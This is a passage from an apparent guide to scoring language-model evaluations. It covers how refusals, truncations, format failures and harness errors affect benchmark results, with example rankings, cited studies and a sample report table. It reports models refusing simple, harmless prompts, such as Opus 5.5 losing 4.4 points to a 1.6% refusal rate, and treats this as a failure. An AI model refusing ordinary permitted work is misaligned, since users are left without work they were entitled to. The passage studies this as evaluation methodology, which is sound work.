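One refusal among 24 otherwise perfect responses lowers this score from 1 to 5/15, or a third. Two refusals on the same prompt lower it to 1/15, and three lower it to zero.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused only 1.6% of the time, but this lowered its score by 4.4 points, from 67.4% to 63.0%. Its refusals affected six of the 136 families (4.4%). If they had been spread at random, about 23% of sequences of 16 responses would have contained at least one, and the loss would have been roughly 15 points. Refusals made up 3% of failures across all 18 models but 18% of Opus 5.5's, so the overall breakdown understates how much they mattered for this model.

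Kelly and colleagues recalculated the scores with every refusal, truncation and harness error counted as right. Three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places.

| | Non-answers counted as failures | Non-answers counted as right | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 76.4% | 76.4% | 8 → 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 76.9% | 9 → 8 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 68.9% | 10 → 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% | 70.0% | 11 → 10 |
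| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.7% | 44.7% | 15 → 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 41.6% | 45.6% | 16 → 15 |

Opus 5.5 stayed in 12th place. The two score columns are in effect the lower and upper bounds for this metric, so the order within each pair depends on what the missing answers would have been. The ranks would be uncertain even with no missing answers, because each of these scores has a 95% margin of error of about seven or eight points.

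### When a non-answer should count as a failure

For someone choosing a model for a job, a non-answer is usually a failure, because the user doesn't get what they asked for. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model shouldn't refuse simple, harmless tasks. The main exception is abstaining when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer.

When an evaluation measures knowledge or reasoning, it is better to treat non-answers as missing and report the bounds on the score. Claude Fable 5 failed to answer 47 reworded LALA prompts, all of which were blocked by a content filter, according to the logs. Counting these non-answers as zeros lowers the model's score, but they provide no evidence about its understanding of language.

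Format failures should count as errors when producing the format is part of the task. *GraphInstruct* (2026), which tests whether models can generate graphs, gives unreadable graphs no credit for validity. It also reports that, of 180,000 planned responses, 12,760 failed to parse, 96 were truncated and 74 were lost to timeouts. By contrast, *LatentMD* (2026) excludes truncated responses from its study of errors in Markdown, a text-formatting language, because the study is about complete documents. This exclusion is reasonable, but it could understate the error rate if longer documents are more likely both to contain errors and to hit the length limit.

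In a safety test, a refusal may be the correct response. A test of bias should keep refusals as a separate outcome, as Kashif and colleagues recommend.

A harness error isn't the model's failure for any of these purposes, and the evaluator should rerun the question. The evaluator should set the rules for rerunning in advance so that nobody reruns only the disappointing results. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) allows one retry after a network or server error and none after a refusal, truncation or unreadable answer. It also allows failure rates to differ by at most one percentage point between the conditions it compares. That limit alone wouldn't be enough if failures were common, because two prompts could each lose 30% of their answers on different questions.

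When non-answers are rare, how an evaluation counts them may hardly matter. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in requests that would shift power, reports a refusal rate for its Swahili prompts of 26.6% with truncated responses included and 25.4% without them. Publishing both figures lets readers see that the choice makes little difference.

### What to report

The rule for detecting non-answers belongs in the report because a small change to it can alter the result. Kashif and colleagues first searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and found 71 refusals in their second set of prompts. Including curly apostrophes raised the count to 91 and the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76. For one model that Moon tested, a model grader classified 20% of replies as abstentions, but only 1% met a rule that required an explicit declaration.

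The following table shows a compact report for setting B. The settings are invented, and the estimates are the ones calculated above.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Counts by outcome | 340 right, 260 wrong (60 conceptual errors, 200 slips), 400 abstentions; no refusals, format failures, truncations or harness errors |
| Prompt | full text, including the instruction to abstain when unsure |
| Answer format | free working, then a line with ANSWER, a colon and a number |
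| Decoding settings | temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, high reasoning effort, one response per question |
| Caps | 32,768 tokens including reasoning; no response reached the cap |
| Detection rule | stop signal, then parser, then model grader (prompt attached); a person checked 50 labels |
| Retries | one after a network or server error, none after any other non-answer |
| Bounds | accuracy 34% to 74%; conceptual share of wrong answers 9% to 70% |
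| Estimates after re-asking 100 skipped questions | accuracy 40% ± 2.4 points; conceptual share 50% ± 5 points |
| Uncertainty not included in those margins | choice of the 1,000 questions; variation between runs of the same prompt |
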